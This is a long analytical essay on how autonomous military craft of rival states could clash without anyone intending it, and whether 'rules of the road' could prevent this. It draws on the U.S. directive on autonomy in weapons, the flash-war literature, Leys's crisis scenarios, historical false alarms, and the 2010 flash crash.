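# Unintended clashes between autonomous military systems, and rules of the road to prevent them

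## What counts as an unintended engagement

Armed forces use a growing number of uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles, some of which can act without a person commanding each action. When rival states send such craft into the same waters or airspace, the craft might exchange fire even though neither government wanted a fight. The main concern is speed, because software can respond to software before an officer can intervene. No one has documented a war that began this way, so anyone judging the risk must rely on theory, related cases such as accidents with automated weapons, and the record of rules that rivals have accepted.

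In a hypothetical case, countries A and B both claim a reef, and each keeps an uncrewed patrol boat armed with a machine gun near it. Boat A has a standing instruction to run at intruders and turn them away. Boat B's software treats any vessel within 300 metres as an attacker if it is heading straight for the boat at more than 25 knots. One night, boat A turns towards boat B from 600 metres away, at 30 knots. About 19 seconds later it crosses the 300-metre line, and boat B opens fire. Boat A has permission to defend itself and returns fire within a second. The duty officers ashore, watching over a delayed video link, then see that both boats are damaged.

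Both boats are uncrewed systems, which have nobody aboard, whether a person or a computer is steering. Both are also autonomous systems, which select and carry out actions without a further human command once activated. An alert officer might have made some use of the 19 seconds, but the one second between the first burst and the reply is an example of machine speed, a pace too fast for a human to judge each step before the next one comes.

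### The official definition and its edges

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which governs autonomy in American weapons, defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or things that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets" of American military operations. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The definition can apply to any navy if the reference to American operations is removed.

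An engagement is unintended if the people responsible did not mean it to happen, regardless of whether the weapon worked or how much damage it did. In the reef case, somebody in country B approved the 300-metre rule and so intended boat B to fire on attackers, but nobody intended it to fire on a boat doing a routine blocking manoeuvre. Boat B's burst was therefore an unintended engagement, though an official in country A could fairly reply that country B wrote the rule and is responsible for the result. Boat A's return fire was intended, because its commanders wanted it to shoot back when shot at. So one exchange of fire can include both an unintended engagement and an intended one, a second apart.

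The current public edition of the directive dates from 25 January 2023 and replaced one from 2012. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande report that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon appears to have published no new edition by early December, although it could have finished one without releasing it.

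### Three causes

Suppose a fault in boat B's radar shows boat A at 290 metres when the true distance is 900 metres, and boat B fires. The cause is a malfunction, meaning that a part or a line of code did not work as its makers intended.

Now suppose the radar is fine, but boat A is racing to help a fishing boat that has capsized just behind boat B. Boat B's software applies its rule correctly, but in a situation its designers did not foresee.

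In the original story, both boats work as designed under ordinary conditions. Boat A follows its rule to block intruders, boat B follows its rule to defend itself, and the interaction between them leads to firing. Either rule might have caused no trouble for years if the other side had written its own rule differently.

Malfunctions, unforeseen situations and interactions between opposing systems require different remedies. A navy can find malfunctions by testing its own equipment. It can reduce the number of unforeseen situations by testing more widely, or by restricting where and when a system may operate. Interactions are harder for one side to deal with alone, because it cannot run trials against the other side's software and is unlikely to know what is in it. If agreed rules of conduct have a special use for autonomous craft, it is probably in dealing with these interactions.

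American policy covers the three causes unevenly. In the directive, the U.S. Department of Defense defines "failure" broadly to include human error, coding errors, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". This definition clearly covers malfunctions and unforeseen situations. It has to be stretched to cover interaction, because it requires that a system be unable to perform as intended or designed, and boat B performed exactly as designed. The Department does require testers to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior" and to test against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures, but boat A was on patrol and wasn't taking countermeasures.

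The Department also does not aim to eliminate unintended engagements. The directive's glossary defines minimizing failure as reducing them to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. That is a reasonable standard for a weapon in wartime, but in peacetime even a low rate can lead to several clashes if encounters are frequent. If one encounter in 10,000 went wrong (an invented figure), two fleets whose craft met 20,000 times a year should expect about two clashes a year.

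### Who controls the craft

Some drones are remotely operated rather than autonomous, though people often use "drone" and "autonomous weapon" interchangeably. A remotely operated craft has nobody aboard, but an operator elsewhere actively controls it. If two such craft shoot at each other, two people have decided to fire, so the clash differs little from one between crewed boats.

Autonomy in weapons concerns the choice of target. The Department calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Picking out one particular flotilla counts as selecting a specific group, but authorising fire on any boat of a certain model does not, because the Department does not accept a general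 type as a specific group. Boat B, with its rule about speed and distance, is clearly autonomous.

A second distinction concerns what the human can still do. A system usually called "human in the loop" acts only after a person approves, while a "human on the loop" system goes ahead unless a person stops it. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) cautions that these terms are not universally agreed legal categories, and that real control depends on whether an operator can intervene before the engagement. The Department counts the second kind of system as autonomous and calls it "operator-supervised". Such a system must let operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". It is doubtful that operators could do so at the reef, where the reply came one second after the first burst.

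The U.S. Department of Defense normally requires two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts some weapons from this senior review, including operator-supervised systems that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vessels against materiel, meaning equipment rather than people. An American version of boat B, firing on another uncrewed boat while an operator watched, would seem to fit the exemption, though the ordinary rules on testing and acquisition would still apply. The directive does not cover unarmed craft, such as two unarmed patrol boats that rammed each other, or autonomous cyber capabilities.

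These categories are American. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that international forums had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. States settled some basic elements of one in September, Outlook India reported, but they have yet to agree on what any binding rules should contain. Even in the American debate, writers routinely mix up the directive's terms, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Bondar and Mande's more basic complaint is that people read the definition as if it applied to the drone or the missile, when the choice of target is moving into software that fuses sensor data and assigns targets to many craft at once. They want the directive to cover that software too. This seems right for unintended clashes, since two such programs could interact badly across a whole fleet, not just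 between two boats.

### A clash is not yet a war

If the conflict grows after the shooting at the reef, the escalation may be accidental or inadvertent. Accidental escalation results from an accident or an unplanned incident, such as when boat B's radar fails, boat A sinks, and country A retaliates. Inadvertent escalation results from a deliberate act that affected the rival in a way nobody foresaw. For example, country A's admirals may have chosen the blocking manoeuvre to show firmness, without knowing that boat B's software would treat it as an attack. The two can be hard to tell apart with autonomous systems, because the deliberate act may be a setting that somebody approved a year earlier and has since forgotten.

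In both cases, much more would have to happen before two damaged boats led to a war. Ministers could learn of the incident, believe the worst or feel pressure to respond, and order a strike. Alternatively, more boats, aircraft and cyber defences could respond automatically to the first shots and to one another, spreading the fighting before anyone can call it off. Writers call this second, still hypothetical outcome a "flash war", by analogy with the "flash crash" of automated stock markets.

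Evidence that clashes happen does not show that they lead to wars. A study could show convincingly that patrol boats with badly matched rules will fire on each other every few months without showing whether any government would go to war over an uncrewed boat. The lack of casualties could make war less likely, because leaders may find the loss easier to dismiss. It could also make war more likely if, for the same reason, they take more risks with uncrewed craft or shoot at a rival's more readily.

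### What armed forces have fielded by late 2026

Most uncrewed craft in combat today still depend on people. Drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, by Bondar and Mande's account, yet it typically takes three to six people to hit one target with one small drone. Most of these craft crash or drift off course when their radio link is jammed, which gives both armies a strong reason to shift more of the work to onboard computers.

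Accounts differ on how autonomous Russia's drones are, even within a single paper. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The best-documented case is a strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. According to Outlook India's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, human operators sent the drone towards the station, and its onboard software then appears to have picked the exact target, probably propane tanks. The evidence comes from wreckage and from Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Russia has not confirmed it. Ukraine's newer interceptor drones are less autonomous. An operator selects the incoming drone and gives the order, and the interceptor does the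 rest, which would make it semi-autonomous in American terminology.

The United States has had some narrowly autonomous weapons for decades. In automatic mode, the Navy's Phalanx gun finds, tracks and fires on incoming missiles by itself. Beyond such close-in defences, the official position is restrictive. "Department AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets", a Pentagon official told Bloomberg in a story carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That statement can be true even though Phalanx fires by itself, because a weapon can meet the directive's definition of autonomy without using AI.

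American plans point towards much more of it. The same Bloomberg story reported that the military had revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, without announcing the change, to anticipate "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive action in February and March against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's group for buying and integrating autonomous systems began in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, and the request for fiscal year 2027 was about $54 billion.

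No headquarters exists yet to run all this. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the planned command should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon intends to choose its first permanent commander by 7 January.

There are some signs that oversight is thin. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on six of the projects had identified risks in operational use, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Ten is a small sample, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

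Much less is clear about China. Its defence ministry said in March 2026 that weapons using AI must remain under human control, but this policy statement does not show what Chinese forces have in service. Israel likewise says that its AI tools assist analysts and that officers approve each target.

Bondar and Mande describe uncrewed surface vessels as tied to a human operator, like aerial drones. If they are right, the example of the two boats at the reef belongs to the near future. Autonomous cyber systems are the hardest to place in the present or the future, because states rarely disclose what they have.

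The combat systems that would make an unintended clash most likely are mostly still on order, so rivals have some time to decide how those systems should behave when they meet. They could agree on rules of the road, which govern conduct without limiting how many craft each side owns. Such rules are a confidence-building measure, a usually voluntary step that lowers the risk of misreading a rival. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a set of them for their crewed ships and aircraft in 1972. Whether similar rules are worth pursuing for autonomous systems depends on whether clashes that nobody ordered can really happen between such systems and spread, and whether rivals who distrust each other would accept rules against them out of self-interest alone.

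## Theory: how fast automated responses could start a fight

### Where the argument came from

The flash war argument took shape between 2016 and 2019, mostly in the work of four people. One was Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who had led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he defined an autonomous system's "damage potential" as the damage it could do, once it started to go wrong, before a person could correct it. A missile battery that goes wrong can do far more damage in a few seconds than a household thermostat can do in a day.

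Scharre was mostly concerned with accidents inside one military, such as every weapon of one type failing at once and hitting friendly forces. But in a chapter on rivals, he drew the comparison with the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading deepened a sudden fall in American share prices. He noted that regulators can make a stock exchange suspend trading, whereas in war "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'".

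Jürgen Altmann, a physicist in Dortmund, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist in Munich, were more interested in relations between states. Their main worry was crisis instability, where the weapons themselves give each side a reason to attack quickly in a crisis, before it has checked the facts. They made the case in a blog post, *Speed Kills*, in April 2016, and Sauer made it again that year in the Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) gives the fullest version.

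Scharre developed the argument in his book *Army of None* (2018), which he presented at the Carnegie Council that May. By September he was warning readers of Foreign Policy (2018) about a "flash war". Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, published an article called "When Speed Kills" in 2019. GovAI's summary of his talk on the subject, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, covers arms races, crises and wartime escalation. In remarks summarised in NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz also pointed out that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker victory or a quicker defeat. Leaders who expect to win or lose within minutes have a reason to act early.

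### How the argument runs

Secrecy keeps each side from testing its machines against the other's. Scharre observed that an enemy who can predict a system can also exploit it. If country A learned of boat B's 300-metre rule, it could keep its boats 310 metres away all night without risk, or bait boat B into firing first on camera. Country B therefore has reason to hide the rule, even though publishing it might well have prevented the exchange at the reef.

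Experience may not help much either. Leys (2018) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* that both sides will keep replacing their systems, so lessons from one encounter may not apply to the next. Sauer's more sweeping claim that the interaction of two adversaries' systems "could never be trained, tested, nor truly foreseen" seems too strong. A navy can't find out which guess about the other side's rules is right, but it can simulate its boats against a hundred guesses and reject any design that does badly against many of them.

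Each side also fears being slower than the other. Robert Work, then the American deputy secretary of defense, said in March 2016 that the United States would let machines make lethal decisions only in areas where events move faster than people can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. But he conceded, in remarks that Altmann and Sauer quote, that the United States might have to reconsider if a competitor was more willing to delegate such decisions. Two months later he asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that made decisions faster, "even if they're bad" (quoted in Scharre, *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War*, 2018).

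*Preventing a flash war*, by Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, compares escalation to a prisoner's dilemma. In that game each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The decision to delegate military responses to machines may have the same structure. A force that delegates can respond faster, which gives it an edge if its rival keeps humans in charge. If the rival delegates too, a force that kept humans in charge may lose because it is slower. Both sides therefore delegate, and both face a risk of escalation that neither wanted.

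However, the comparison holds only if each side would rather be the only one to delegate than have both sides hold back. If both navies think a runaway clash would be worse than losing a few seconds' advantage, each would be willing to keep humans in charge as long as the other did. The obstacle would then be mistrust rather than temptation, and an agreement would be much easier to sustain because neither side would gain by cheating. Nobody knows which description fits the United States and China, and it may differ between weapons.

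Altmann and Sauer accept that armed forces also have a reason to keep people in the decision chain, because machines could kill friendly troops at high speed. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025, Scharre said that senior American officers want humans in control and that militaries tend to be conservative about changing that. He thought what works on the battlefield would eventually decide the matter, probably over several decades.

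Suppose both sides have delegated combat decisions to software and a crisis begins. Altmann and Sauer describe two swarms of armed drones close to each other. Each swarm's software has to react to signs of attack within a split second, by evading or perhaps by firing before the other side can destroy the swarm. It might misclassify a glint of sunlight as a rocket's flame, or a sudden turn as the start of an attack run. Only this first reaction needs to be a mistake. If one swarm fires in error, the other swarm's software correctly classifies the fire as an attack, and every later response may be what the designers wanted.

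Tshilidzi Marwala's *The Politics of Speed* (United Nations University, April 2026) describes a version in which nobody fires at first. One side's AI estimates a 70 percent chance of enemy aggression, so its forces take up a defensive posture. The other side's AI classifies that posture as preparation for an attack, its forces respond, and the first system's forecast appears to have come true. This could happen, but it would often be slow, since moving ships and loading aircraft take hours and people would have a chance to notice. It would be quick only if the posture were something like switching on targeting radars.

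The last part of the argument is that people find out too late. Scharre notes that even when an operator supervises the system, the data takes time to arrive, and the operator then has to recognise the problem and decide what to do. Altmann and Sauer put the communication delay at up to a few seconds and the thinking time at a few minutes. Brown, Gould and Hamilton argue that without a way to halt all sides, human involvement may "only delay rather than prevent" escalation, because a commander who switches off his own weapons is still under fire from the enemy's.

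### An illustration with numbers

A simple calculation shows how these parts fit together. All of its numbers are invented for illustration. Let the first hostile act have a strength of 1, and let each response be g times as strong as the act it answers. If a response comes every t seconds and humans need T seconds to intervene, the strength of the last response before they do is:

strength = g^(T/t)

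Set T at 120 seconds, which fits Altmann and Sauer's "few minutes" for thinking, if a little generously to the humans.

| Seconds between responses | g | Responses in 120 seconds | Strength of the last response | Strength of all acts added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 12 | 8.9 | 48.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 12 | 0.28 | 7.5 |
| 60 | 1.2 | 2 | 1.44 | 3.6 |

If responses come every 10 seconds and each is 20 percent stronger than the one before, the last is almost nine times as strong as the first act. The same 20 percent increase has little effect if responses come once a minute, because the officers step in after two of them. If each response is 10 percent weaker than the act it answers, the exchange fades at any speed. It still does harm, because the acts add up to more than seven times the original, but the total could never exceed ten times the original, even if nobody intervened.

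The result depends only on the ratio of T to t. Halving the time humans need, from 120 seconds to 60, cuts the result from 8.9 to about 3.0, and so does making the machines wait 20 seconds instead of 10. In theory, better alarms and video links would therefore help as much as a deliberate pause in the software. An armed force can improve its alarms on its own, but a pause puts it at a disadvantage if the other side doesn't pause too.

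A country that can't see the other side's response rules can't calculate whether an exchange will escalate. Suppose country A's boats always reply with 0.8 times the force they receive, and country B's with 1.5 times. Country A could confirm in tests that its own software is restrained, yet each round trip would multiply the force by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and six round trips in 120 seconds would roughly triple it. If country A lowered its own figure to 0.6, the product would be 0.9 and the exchange would die down. One side can therefore sometimes damp an exchange alone, but it has to guess how much restraint is enough, and it is hit harder than it hits back until the exchange ends.

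The calculation leaves out a good deal, including limits on ammunition and the time a missile takes to reach its target. With one response per second and g at 1.2, the last response would be about three billion times as strong as the first, which is absurd. A real exchange between patrol boats ends when they run out of ammunition or sink, and it can keep growing only if other craft join in.

Real systems also have thresholds. Boat B does nothing to a vessel 310 metres away but opens fire on one at 299 metres, so its g is zero for small provocations and large for slightly bigger ones. Thresholds could prevent most incidents, which would make the danger rarer than a constant g suggests, but they would also make the remaining incidents more abrupt. Finally, in the calculation, the fight ends when humans take over, but officers who find a boat sunk might decide to keep fighting.

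### The reward for striking first

Officers who write the rules for these systems will consider what wins battles, and at sea that is often the first effective attack. Thomas Shugart explains why in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024). Between navies of similar quality, the larger one almost always wins, but missiles can change which navy is larger within minutes. For example, if a fleet of eight ships surprises a fleet of ten and sinks four, it then has eight ships against six.

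Shugart thinks this incentive is especially strong between the United States and China. The Chinese navy relies heavily on missiles, and Chinese doctrine favours sudden attack. China's Rocket Force missiles would do far more damage to aircraft parked together, ships at their piers and headquarters still full of staff than to forces that had time to disperse. Each side probably intends to paralyse the other's command network early, so each has a reason to act while it still can. He thinks either side could escalate ferociously just because it believed an attack was coming.

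*Fear the First Strike*, an essay on the Scholar's Stage website, contrasts this with the Cold War in Europe and Korea, where the likely battlefields were heavily fortified strips of land. Attacking them successfully took planning and massed troops. These strong defences gave each side time in a crisis, but ships have no comparable fortifications.

Altmann and Sauer expect that when two rivals both have autonomous weapons, each will be more tempted to attack first. Machines put no soldiers at risk, they can be cheap, and a swarm can attack from many directions at once, so the side that attacks first could gain a lot at little risk or expense. Swarms might also threaten the radars, antennas and launchers that a rival's nuclear forces depend on, and that possibility would make the rival more nervous.

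The evidence from Ukraine is mixed. Scharre told Rodriguez that drones seem to have made the land front more static, because neither army can mass troops for an assault without being seen from above. At sea, Ukraine sank or damaged several Russian warships worth hundreds of millions of dollars with drone boats that cost a few tens of millions. That supports the view that attackers have the advantage at sea, though only against large, expensive ships. An enemy would gain much less from a surprise salvo against a fleet of many small uncrewed boats spread over a wide area, so the same technology could also weaken the incentive to strike first.

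The incentive to fire first affects the risk of unintended clashes mainly through the software settings. An admiral who believes that the first salvo decides the battle is likely to want craft that fire on early signs of attack, which means low thresholds and a high g. Those settings would make sense in a war, but they could cause an unintended clash if the same craft use them on peacetime patrols, or if commanders switch them on as a precaution during a crisis.

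### Leys's five crises

Nathan Leys, then a law student at Yale, wrote five scenarios to work out what this would mean for governments in a crisis. The scenarios draw on real events and on weapons similar to existing ones. They are thought experiments, so they show how a crisis might go but not how likely it is.

In a hypothetical clash much like the one at the reef, an American F-35 fighter and four autonomous escort drones fly through an air defence zone that China has declared over contested islands in the South China Sea. A Chinese drone harasses the group and comes so close that one escort's software classes it as an imminent danger to the pilot. The escort is too near the fighter to shoot, so it rams the Chinese drone. Each government accuses the other of recklessness and sends more uncrewed patrols. Leys thinks autonomous systems would make such crises more likely but less dangerous,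 partly because no pilot would have died.

His darkest scenario begins when an American drone, without a human order, classifies the radar of an autonomous Chinese air defence system as hostile and attacks it pre-emptively. The clash destroys both machines along with their records, so neither side can establish what happened, and a wider conflict follows. Early in that conflict, the United States orders a handful of autonomous submersibles to sink any Chinese warship they meet, and each side then wrecks much of the other's satellite communications. Two weeks later the United Nations brokers a ceasefire. One of the submersibles, out of contact and still following its orders, sinks a Chinese cruiser in the Strait of Malacca. The Americans have to admit that they cannot call off the others until they have restored their satellites, and China breaks off the talks.

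This scenario is more convincing on how a war might drag on than on how it starts. Leys doesn't explain how one destroyed radar led to a general conflict, which is the step a sceptic would most want to see. But the problem with the submersibles arises even though they work as designed. They cannot receive new orders in the sea where they operate, so their government cannot make a believable promise to stop.

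In another scenario, a Russian air defence battery near the Syrian border shoots down a Turkish military jet carrying prominent politicians, and Russia says the targeting software may have malfunctioned. Turkey demands American military action under the NATO treaty. Nobody can check the Russian claim, but Leys thinks the United States could accept it anyway, because it would give a government that doesn't want to fight a reason not to.

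In Leys's Korean case, American troops near the border with North Korea deter an invasion because some of them would be killed in it, making an American response almost certain. If Congress replaced them with robot sentries, South Korea might doubt the American commitment. The United States could restore confidence by programming the machines to strike North Korea automatically if enough troops crossed the border, with no way to call off the strike. But then a software fault or a large military exercise could start a war. The government would have given up control deliberately, to make its threat credible, rather than lost it by oversight, which is the usual worry.

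In the remaining scenario, an American president considers using stealthy autonomous aircraft to protect refugees from a dictatorship with strong air defences. The low risk to pilots makes intervention more attractive, and an impressive success might prompt other countries to build similar weapons. This scenario has little to do with clashes between rival machines.

### Travel times

Perhaps the best objection to the flash war argument is that most weapons are slow compared with computers. A missile flying at 300 metres a second takes about five and a half minutes to cover 100 kilometres, and a warship at 30 knots takes nearly eleven minutes to move 10 kilometres. At these speeds, a person has time to think for two minutes before responding. Software could order a counter-attack as soon as it detected the enemy's launch, but a commander gains nothing by firing after five seconds rather than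 200, as long as his own missiles launch before the enemy's arrive. Waiting gives him time to check more sensors and discover a false alarm.

Altmann and Sauer's own history can support the objection. During the Cold War, both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack, for example when someone accidentally fed a training tape into a warning system. Officers had time to check because bombers needed hours to arrive and ballistic missiles needed 10 to 30 minutes. Altmann and Sauer fear that armed forces will give up such checks in the pursuit of speed. But autonomy doesn't shorten a missile's flight, so a government that gave up the checks while the missile still took 20 minutes to arrive would be doing so by choice.

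The objection is much weaker at short range. At 10 kilometres the same missile arrives in 33 seconds, and at the reef a bullet crosses the gap in less than a second. Rivals' craft come this close in peacetime when they shadow and block each other around disputed islands. Travel time gives even less protection in cyberspace, where an attack can arrive almost instantly. Scharre now expects AI adoption to be fastest and most dangerous in cyberwarfare, because logistics limit the pace of physical war.

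A fast exchange between automated systems could also start a slower conflict between governments. If two sides' automated cyber defences began attacking each other's networks, they might disable a computer that also handles nuclear warnings. The government that lost the computer might think its rival was preparing a first strike. It would then have hours to decide what to do, but it would be reacting to something its rival never intended.

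Brown, Gould and Hamilton imagine an AI system that warns of Russian tanks entering the Suwałki Gap, the strip of land along the border between Poland and Lithuania, and proposes several responses. With only minutes to answer and no practical way to verify the report, the commander may simply approve what the system proposes. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, explore a related idea in a short story about a flash war. American and Chinese leaders themselves authorise a limited nuclear exchange in the western Pacific, although neither side has used fully autonomous weapons.

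In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green warn that machine speed and automation bias, the habit of trusting a computer too readily, could increase the risk of unintended escalation. But they also say that autonomous systems, used properly, could reduce accidents and "buy more time for decision-makers in a crisis".

The case of Stanislav Petrov fits both halves of that view. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that a real first strike would involve more than five. He correctly reported a malfunction, as the satellites had picked up sunlight reflected off clouds. Scharre uses the story to show the value of a human in the loop. But better automated sensors might have ruled out the alarm before it reached Petrov, and he had time to use his judgement only because missiles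 take a while to cross the Arctic.

Travel times make a flash war between distant fleets or nuclear forces look unlikely, unless governments fail to use the time they have. The argument that fast automated responses could start a fight still mostly holds for small craft at close quarters and for computer networks. A clash there would do the least physical damage at first, so the case for fearing war depends heavily on whether it would then escalate.

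### Do wars start by accident?

Some historians doubt that major wars start without a government choosing them. The Cold War historian Marc Trachtenberg has argued that leaders in 1914 were not swept into war by their own mobilisation plans, because they understood when they ordered mobilisation that it would probably mean war. If he is right, there is almost no precedent for a flash war, which would be a major war that no government chose. Shugart wants rules for uncrewed craft but concedes that few major wars have grown out of chance encounters.

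The First World War used to be the standard example of an accidental war, and it closely resembles the flash war argument. Statesmen supposedly lost control of the decision to rigid railway timetables, as they might to software today. Shugart notes that many historians have since concluded that Germany wanted a short, decisive war against France and Russia and found its reason in the events of July. He also writes that Germany invaded Belgium on purpose but failed to anticipate that Britain would treat the invasion as grounds for war, though how surprised the Germans were is open to dispute. If Shugart is right, 1914 is poor evidence that wars start by accident and better evidence of inadvertent escalation.

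The Gulf of Tonkin incident of August 1964 better supports the worry about machines, because false sensor readings contributed to a war. American destroyers reported a night attack by North Vietnamese torpedo boats. Tension from an earlier clash, bad weather and spurious radar returns had misled the crews, and the attack appears never to have happened. The United States bombed North Vietnam the next day and later entered the war directly.

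Yet the imaginary attack didn't lead to war at machine speed. The commander on the scene cabled his doubts within hours, and Washington had time to wait for a proper review. Shugart describes a defence secretary who appears to have lied to Congress and the public because he wanted deeper American involvement. The imaginary attack gave the government an opportunity to do what it was already inclined to do. Trachtenberg's supporters could cite the case as evidence for their view, since people chose the war when they had time to deliberate.

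Supporters of the flash war argument can reply that the historical record comes from a world in which a human had to make every important decision. Officers like Petrov kept false alarms from leading to nuclear war, and delegating decisions to machines would remove some of those officers. The record is therefore weak evidence of what would happen without human restraint. Shugart adds that conditions in the western Pacific are worse than in most past crises, partly because both sides would gain so much from striking first.

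This reply is correct but proves less than its supporters need. Letting an autonomous system defend a patrol boat doesn't let it decide whether to retaliate, and in most crises ministers would have hours or days to make that decision. But they would be deciding after craft had been sunk, with each side's sensors showing that the other had fired.

Tonkin suggests that the result would then depend largely on what those ministers already wanted. Those who expected or hoped for war could treat the incident as proof that it had begun, while those who wanted calm would have good reason to look for a way out. The risk of war from an unintended clash is therefore probably concentrated in the worst crises, when armed forces are also most likely to have set their machines to respond quickly.

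### Disowning the machine

Leaders who want to avoid escalation could blame a clash on the machine. A government can't easily disown a captain who opened fire, but it can plausibly blame software, and the other side can choose to believe it. Leys writes, "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb." If this works, autonomous systems would give leaders a way to de-escalate that crewed ships don't. The flash war argument would then be much weaker, because even a two-minute exchange at machine speed could end in an apology.

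A government that attacked on purpose would also claim a malfunction, so the claim is weak evidence and mostly helps a victim who already wants to avoid a fight. Scharre makes a similar point about 1983. Soviet leaders could have used the hotline to ask Washington whether it had launched missiles, but the United States would have denied a real launch, so they could have learned little from the answer.

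Leys acknowledges that leaders may hold the owner of a weapon responsible anyway, and may retaliate to protect their credibility. The excuse would also be hard to believe if a country's boats malfunctioned three times in a year, always near the same reef and to that country's advantage. A rival might conclude that the country was claiming malfunctions as a tactic, and set its own boats to fire sooner.

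Records could make an honest excuse more believable, if the machine survived and its owner were willing to show them. But the logs needed to prove a fault would also reveal the response rules that the navy wanted to keep secret. A government also needs to be able to stop the machine, since disowning one attack does not prevent the next. The Americans in Leys's South China Sea scenario could not do this, and an apology for one sunken cruiser meant little to China while the other submersibles were still searching for targets.

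## Evidence from markets and computer networks

Independently built automated systems already interact at machine speed in financial markets. Trading firms write their own software, keep it secret and try to profit at each other's expense, so no firm can test its programs against everyone else's. Two navies with autonomous patrol boats would have much the same problem. Markets also keep better records than navies do, and economists have studied one breakdown, the flash crash of 6 May 2010, in great detail.

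### The flash crash, minute by minute

The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes its central passage and adds its own analysis of the trading records. All times below are New York time.

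At 2:32 p.m., on a day when prices were already swinging, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and the fund company was selling to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went through.

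Other firms absorbed the sales at first. Some were high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell all day but hold very little at any moment. Others bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. By 2:45 the company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts and buyers were disappearing. At 2:45:28, the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the level that morning.

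At that moment the exchange's computer halted E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. Many shares kept falling, partly because small investors had standing orders to sell if the price dropped to a set level. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back where it had started.

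The 9 percent rule could have created a feedback loop, because heavier trading made the program sell faster and its sales added to the trading. But the loop could sustain itself only if each contract sold led to more than about 11 contracts of trading in the next minute (1 ÷ 0.09). Below that threshold, the extra selling would fade, like an exchange of fire in which each response is weaker than the last. It's hard to tell from the daily totals whether trading reached it. Volume on 6 May was more than double the average of the previous three days, but nervous investors would have traded more anyway.

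### The dispute over the cause

Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts by their behaviour and classified 16 as high-frequency traders. On the three days before the crash, these 16 did about a third of all E-mini trading. Yet together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the total stayed below 6,000 even with the slower market makers included, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

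Just before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had accumulated, and the price fell further. But the statistical relationship between their holdings and the price was the same during the crash as on the three days before. Their programs seem to have done what they always did, so watching them on a calm day would have revealed no fault. This is the closest real counterpart to the reef case, in which both boats follow their rules and still end up shooting.

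Kirilenko and colleagues described the role of high-frequency traders in the crash differently over the years. In a 2011 draft, they concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. In the 2014 draft, they wrote that the traders "did not cause" the crash but contributed to it by getting their trades in ahead of others. In the abstract of the later journal version, they wrote only that the traders' pattern of trading did not change.

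The economists Menkveld and Yueshen, in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, offer what they call suggestive evidence for another explanation. Firms that normally keep prices aligned between markets may have stopped doing so, which left the mutual fund company selling to the few buyers in one market. This explanation allows that a large sale started the trouble, but it puts more weight on the broken link between markets than on any trader's speed.

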